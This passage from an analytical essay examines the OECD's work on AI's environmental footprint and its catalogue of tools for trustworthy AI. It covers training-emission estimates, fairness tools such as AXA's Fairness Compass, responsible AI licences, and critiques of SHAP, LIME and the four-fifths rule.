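This correction is convincing, but it concerns past estimates. The blog post also uses Google's energy records to argue that AI's consumption is under control. Based on one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021, Patterson and colleagues found that machine learning took less than 15% of Google's energy each year. But Google's total energy use was growing, so a steady share means machine learning was using more energy every year.

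The 747-fold reduction has other limits. It covers emissions from running the computers and the building that houses them, but not from manufacturing chips and data centres. Patterson and colleagues suspected that manufacturing computing equipment of all kinds was the bigger climate problem within information technology. The comparison also covers only training, although running trained models used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy. Finally, it measures emissions for a fixed task, but a company can use the savings to train a far larger model.

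Most of the researchers worked for Google, which sells cloud computing, and they advised readers to consider moving to the cloud. However, they left Google's renewable energy purchases out of the calculation, even though counting them would have let the company report zero emissions.

### The OECD's wider account

The OECD took a broader approach in *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications*, also known as the AI footprint report. It came out on 15 November 2022, during the COP27 climate summit, and the blog covered the subject two days later.

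The report separates direct from indirect impacts. Direct impacts come from producing, transporting, operating and disposing of computing equipment. They include the use of water and raw materials as well as energy, and are mostly harmful. Indirect impacts come from what people do with AI, and can be helpful or harmful. For example, AI may reduce emissions by balancing an electricity grid or raise them by encouraging people to buy more. The Google calculation covers only one part of the direct impacts, the operational energy used for training.

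At the time, data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity. This share had stayed flat despite a large increase in computing, and AI was thought to account for a small fraction of it. The OECD was less confident than Google's researchers that this would last, because some studies had found that AI's demand for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving. It identified five gaps in measurement:

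- There are no common standards or indicators.
- Countries, companies and developers collect too little data.
- Statistics rarely separate AI from other computing.
- Most studies stop at energy and emissions during operation.
- Most of the research comes from rich countries, although poorer ones are likely to suffer more of the harm.

The third gap weakens the report's evidence. For AI's share of computing, the report relies on Google's figure and on an unnamed cloud provider's estimate that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. Spending is a poor guide to energy use, and a government can learn little about its own country from either figure.

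### Did training emissions level off?

Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink by 2030 if the whole field adopted the 4Ms. Early evidence was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from a nine-year period and found no consistent rise in emissions within each task. Emissions from machine translation models peaked in 2019 and then fell. That decline fits the prediction for a task that stays roughly the same, but the sample may not represent the field.

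The most direct test is much less favourable. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) used the research group Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, which had enough information to estimate the impact of 234 of its 897 models. For 131, they multiplied the reported training time by the number of chips. For the other 103, they divided the total computation by the chip's top speed, assuming that chips reach about 27% of that speed in practice. Their estimates also included the manufacture of the hardware.

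Energy use, carbon emissions and metal depletion grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips became far more efficient over the same period, but developers used the gains to train larger models. Morand and colleagues see this as consistent with a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. The two trends occurred together in their data, but this doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Competition and investment might have produced larger models anyway.

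They also simulated electricity that became 25% cleaner every year from 2019. After six years, each unit would cause less than a fifth of the original emissions, but the footprint of new models still rose. This is strong evidence against relying on the fourth M. The possible savings are also limited, because even the cleanest grids emit 15–20 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 88 grams for the electricity that trained GLaM. Moving to them would cut emissions by at most another factor of about six.

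Morand and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 used 32.8 gigawatt-hours, about 25 times as much as GPT-3. Electricity for the training run caused about 12,200 tonnes of emissions, 22 times GPT-3's total, and making the hardware added another 3,300 tonnes. The increase between the two OpenAI models was larger than the 14-fold saving Google achieved with GLaM.

Estimates for individual models can be quite inaccurate. For BLOOM, an openly documented language model, the method gives 220 tonnes instead of the published 50–80, mainly because it assumes the wrong electricity supply. The study also leaves out failed and experimental runs, which can account for at least half of a model's development footprint. But errors of this size are small compared with exponential growth over twelve years.

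Training emissions had therefore not levelled off by 2025. This does not disprove the prediction, which allowed until 2030 and depended on universal adoption of the 4Ms. But Patterson and colleagues expected efficiency to keep up with demand, and so far it has not, as emissions have risen even though developers adopted more efficient chips.

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues cited research showing that data centres' energy use grew only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing capacity grew 550%. Morand and colleagues say this pattern no longer holds, citing the International Energy Agency's 2025 report on energy and AI. They also cite Google's and Meta's 2024 environmental reports as signs that AI's overall impact is rising.

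Such totals are a poor test of a prediction about training because they combine training with running models, and AI with search, video and storage. By Google's figures for 2019 to 2021, training took about 4–6% of the company's energy. Doubling that would have raised the total by no more than 6%, and halving it could have gone unnoticed outside the company. Reported emissions are even harder to interpret, because a company that buys renewable energy can report falling emissions while its electricity use rises.

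Only data on individual training runs can settle the matter. Morand and colleagues propose that developers report the training time, the type and number of chips, how heavily the chips were used, and the efficiency and location of the data centre. These are nearly the same quantities as in Google's formula, and Patterson and colleagues had also asked developers to publish their results. The Epoch AI database gives both the training time and the number of chips for only 15% of its models.

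## Tools for trustworthy AI and the catalogue that collects them

In its third project, the OECD tried to help developers follow the AI Principles. A principle such as fairness doesn't specify what a programmer should measure or whom a manager should train. Companies, universities and governments had already produced software, checklists and courses for these purposes, but they were hard to find and compare.

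### The scheme of May 2021

A working group of the Network of Experts surveyed what organisations were doing and received more than 75 responses, according to the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, a blog post of 25 May 2021. Some respondents described tools that others could use. Others described a single application of AI, such as fraud prevention, or simply drew attention to a document. The group kept the reusable tools and sorted them into three kinds:

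- **Technical:** mostly software, for example to detect bias or test a system's security.
- **Procedural:** guidance on running AI projects, such as risk management frameworks.
- **Educational:** training and other ways to inform the people who build, use or are affected by AI.

The scheme describes a tool under seven headings. The first three cover its name and background, its origin, and its type. The fourth, scope, covers the intended users and the stages of an AI system's life that the tool applies to. The last three cover the tool's relevance to the AI Principles and the European Commission's requirements, how easily others can adopt it, and what they gain from adopting it.

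The group tried the scheme on four tools. The first was LinkedIn's fairness toolkit, which is open-source software for reducing bias. The second was an ethics certification programme run by the IEEE, an engineers' association, with codes of conduct for particular sectors. The Danish government contributed the third, a game that teaches businesses about responsible AI. The fourth was a plan for governing AI in the workplace, led by Norwegian trade unions and still at the project stage.

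One form could describe all four, but the trial didn't show whether any of them worked. The OECD wrote that the scheme was "not designed to assess the level of quality" of a tool. A user can learn from the form that a bias detector is free, mature and suited to the testing stage, but not whether it finds bias.

The OECD's full report, *Tools for trustworthy AI*, promised a public database based on the scheme. Blog posts in 2022 already referred to this database, but the OECD did not open it to the public until March 2023, as the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. The 2022 posts therefore presented individual tools that might go into it.

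### Seven companies on their own tools

The largest set of examples came from Business at OECD, which represents companies at the organisation. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had suggested the project, according to the OECD's blog post of 7 April 2022. Evgeniou and Boza (2022) wrote the seven case studies in *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* from interviews with the companies, whose experts also contributed to the text.

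| Company | Tool or practice | Main AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Recommendations for designing, deploying and operating machine-learning systems | Fairness; robustness |
| AXA | Fairness Compass, a decision tree for choosing a definition of fairness | Fairness |
| IBM | FactSheets, standard records of how a model was built and tested | Transparency; accountability |
| Meta | "Why Am I Seeing This?", which explains Facebook's choice of posts and advertisements | Transparency |
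| Microsoft | Help for organisations in understanding how a responsible AI system works | Transparency |
| NEC | Quality assurance based on software quality management | Robustness; accountability |
| PwC | A toolkit of technical aids and governance frameworks | Inclusive growth and well-being |

Some of these tools can enforce requirements as well as give advice. A company can set up IBM's FactSheets to stop a model from moving to the next stage of development until its record meets a condition, such as a completed fairness test.

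The Facebook tool in Meta's case study tells users about only three of the thousands of signals used to rank posts: how often they interact with the person or page behind the post, how often they interact with that type of post, and how popular the source's posts are. Meta defends the short list with its own research, which suggested that longer explanations overwhelm people. That is plausible, but these three signals are only generally the most influential, so a user cannot tell whether another signal mattered more for a particular post.

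The OECD's *Lessons for businesses and regulators on implementing trustworthy AI*, posted on 19 April, summarised the project's advice that companies should employ people who work full-time on AI governance, and that regulators should allow different approaches and consult industry experts. The first recommendation is more credible because it costs companies money, whereas the second would suit them whether or not their tools worked.

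### How AXA's Fairness Compass works

AXA, a French insurer, built the Fairness Compass because fairness has several mathematical definitions and data scientists often pick one without considering where people will use the system. A team using the tool answers a series of questions to choose a definition and records its reasons along the way.

Evgeniou and Boza work through a fictional system that recommends employees for promotion. The team first checks whether a law or company policy calls for a quota or similar measure. If so, the system should select equal numbers or proportional shares from each group. Neither does here, so the team goes on to questions about the data and about which mistakes matter most. The team ends at a definition of fairness called "equalized opportunities", which the decision tree gives when the most serious mistake is to overlook someone who should have been chosen.

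In its usual mathematical form, this definition requires that

P(recommended | deserving, woman) = P(recommended | deserving, man).

Suppose 40 men and 20 women deserve promotion. If the system recommends 30 of those men, or 75%, it must also recommend 15 of those women. It may recommend twice as many men as women and still be fair by this definition.

The hard part is deciding who deserves promotion. If the company judges this by past decisions, and managers used to overlook good women, those women will look undeserving in the data. The system can then pass the test while repeating the managers' mistake. The Compass includes a question about biased records, but the team has to recognise the bias to answer it correctly.

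AXA acknowledged that the tool handled only classification, such as whether to promote someone, and not predictions of an amount. It also didn't help data scientists build a system that met the chosen definition, although AXA planned a library of methods for this.

Researchers could test the Compass by giving several teams the same case and checking whether they reach the same definition, much as CSET did with the classification framework. Evgeniou and Boza accept that different interpretations are possible. A harder test would compare systems built with and without the tool and count how many deserving people each one overlooks. The case study includes neither test. The written record is still useful, because a rejected employee or a regulator can see which definition the company chose and dispute it.

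### Checking for bias

On 18 October 2022 the blog published *New AI technologies can perpetuate old biases*, by staff of the data office at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They recommend that developers ask how the data were collected, whom the sample leaves out and who suffers from errors. One of their examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that helps an American county decide whether to remove a child from a family. The developers found inequities in it, so the county used it only for advice and trained its staff on the gaps.

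Another example shows the limits of human review. Police in Detroit arrested a 25-year-old man after face recognition software misidentified him. The bank's staff say further checks prevented a worse injustice, but by their own account he had already been arrested.

They also argue that people need explanations to challenge decisions. For important decisions, they cite Duke University researchers' advice to prefer models simple enough for a human to follow. For more complex models, they describe two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. They warn that LIME's explanations can be unstable and match the model poorly, and that SHAP needs a lot of computing. A year later, critics objected to the OECD including both methods in its catalogue.

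### Licences that limit what a model is for

A developer can also try to prevent misuse through a model's licence terms. Danish Contractor argued for this in *Responsible AI licenses* on 21 October. Contractor chaired the RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licences, and had helped write the one the post recommends. Another site's summary credits the post to Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis.

The main example is BLOOM, a 46-language model released in July 2022. Anyone may use and adapt it, but the licence forbids certain uses, including publishing machine-generated content without saying so. If a company turns BLOOM into a chatbot, its contracts with customers must include at least the same restrictions. The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Licenses* page explains that this duty also covers people who modify, redistribute or repackage the product. If someone breaks the terms, the original developer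 may restrict the model's use.

To enforce a licence, the developer first has to find out that someone has broken it, and anyone who has downloaded a model can run it privately. A research group may also lack the money to sue a company abroad. One supporter of the licences told Analytics India Magazine that enforcement "will always depend on the licensor". The licences are more likely to influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect than people who intend to commit fraud.

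Traditional open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* questioned whether giving up the most permissive terms was necessary or worthwhile. If a licence's restrictions are vague, a developer with a harmless project may avoid the model.

Contractor matches the licence to each of the ten AI Principles and policy recommendations, which explains what the licence is supposed to achieve but doesn't show whether it works. Contractor was writing three months after BLOOM's release, when there had been little time for evidence of results to emerge. Researchers could check whether products built on BLOOM pass on the restrictions, and whether developers have detected and stopped any breaches. They could also compare misuse of BLOOM with misuse of a similar model under an ordinary open licence.

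The BLOOM licence later got an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, where users can describe their experience with a tool. The entry listed no such accounts. A related licence for BigCode, a project that builds models for writing software, had one, dated June 2023.

### How an entry gets into the catalogue

Anyone can submit a tool, including people who didn't create it. The OECD also collects open-source projects automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It selects popular ones by counting their stars, which users give to projects they like, and forks, which are copies others make to work on. The OECD's help page gives the threshold as the 99th percentile in one passage and as the 90th percentile for each AI Principle in another.

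ChatGPT then drafts labels for these projects, such as the relevant AI Principle, the intended users and the stage of development, and the OECD reviews them. The OECD has used a similar process to search a database of research papers and their code for metrics, the formulas for measuring properties such as fairness.

Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to update their entries, and it removes those that go two years without an update. The two-year limit clears out abandoned software but could also remove a sound guideline that needs no changes. Popularity is an imperfect filter too, since programmers may star a project because it is convenient or well documented.

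The rules on vetting are confusing. According to the help page, OECD staff vet submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but according to the disclaimer at the bottom of the same page, the tools "are not vetted or endorsed". Perhaps the staff check the description but not the tool. If so, the OECD should say this next to each entry, because a listing can be mistaken for approval. Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, called several of its products "approved tools" when it announced that the OECD had accepted them.

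### Three methods that can mislead

In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, published *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a detailed criticism of such collections. Kaye and Dixon reviewed 18 tools for governing AI and found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three problematic methods. In the OECD's catalogue, they found nine entries that featured SHAP, three that featured LIME and three that used the four-fifths rule. Pam Dixon had helped create the catalogue, as Andrews reported in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*.

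**The four-fifths rule** comes from American employment guidelines of 1978. It compares the share of applicants that an employer selects from each group. A rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants fails, because the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

Programmers have built this threshold into software for many countries and purposes. But American officials use it as an initial check and warn that smaller differences can also be discriminatory. The rule takes no account of the candidates' qualifications, and its result depends on which groups the user compares. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 50% of the Black men and white women but 30% of the Black women and white men. The hiring rate is 40% for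 men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the employer passes on sex and on race. But Black women are hired at only three-fifths the rate of Black men.

**SHAP**, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, estimates how much each fact used in a prediction, such as income or address, contributed to it. It adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for working out how much each player contributes to a group's result.

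Suppose a lender's average credit score is 50. The expected score rises to 60 if the model has only the applicant's income, to 54 if it has only the address, and to 70 if it has both. Income adds 10 points when it comes first and 16 when it comes second, an average of 13. Address adds 4 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, an average of 7. The two averages add up to the 20 points above the lender's average.

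The result depends on choices such as which facts count as players, so it is less exact than it looks. The applicant also can't learn from it how much the score would change with a higher income, or whether income is related to repaying loans. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP tools could not accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the tools because they were popular, which is a particular concern for a catalogue that selects software by popularity.

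**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also explains one decision at a time. It makes random changes to the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. For a refused loan, it might generate many slightly different applicants and estimate which changes affect the decision most.

Because the changes are random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same refusal. The simple formula may also fit a complex model badly, even close to the case being explained. And a developer can cheat by building a model that behaves fairly on LIME's artificial applicants but discriminates against real ones.

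SHAP or LIME can still help a programmer find a suspicious pattern to investigate, which is much less risky than using either as proof that a refusal was fair. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that experts disagree about these methods. Their count includes entries that mention a method without depending on it, so it doesn't show that all 15 tools are faulty. Kaye put the finding about the 18 tools more strongly in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024), saying that 38% "included faulty AI fixes".

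The 15 entries were also a small part of the catalogue, which had 700 tools and over 100 metrics by the end of 2023, according to *2023*, the OECD's review of the year. Kaye and Dixon looked for only three methods, so their count is weak evidence about the quality of the rest.

### The OECD's reply and what has changed

Karine Perset of the OECD told Andrews that the organisation knew of the concerns and agreed with them. Perset said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. It was working on a way for people to report problems, and was open to feedback on specific tools and to adversarial testing of uses of LIME and SHAP.

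The OECD could ask for more evidence without testing hundreds of tools itself, which would be expensive and produce results that were soon out of date. Kaye and Dixon proposed expanding the 2021 scheme to cover the context a tool is suited to, its validity and reliability, users' reviews, its data policy and its makers' financial interests. The entry for a bias detector could then state who had tested it, what data they used and who paid, and readers could also learn something from any field left blank.

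The OECD has since added material from other collections. A blog post in April 2024 announced case studies from the British government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* listing. In September 2024 the blog announced the addition of technical standards. Khullar explains in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that these include only published standards specifically about AI, and that the hub will add new ones as they appear. Standards bodies have their own review procedures, so these entries come with more scrutiny than a popular GitHub project, though a standard for measuring bias doesn't show that a particular product meets it.

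The catalogue was still growing in August 2026, although its main page gave no total. The 20 entries on that page included several for testing language models and AI agents, including software that probes them for security flaws. Others were AI products rather than tools for making AI trustworthy, such as Amazon's Nova Premier model, a company platform for building AI applications, and a system that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. The OECD's definition of a tool covers "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", but the water-use system does not clearly fit it. The catalogue still carried the disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted the tools.
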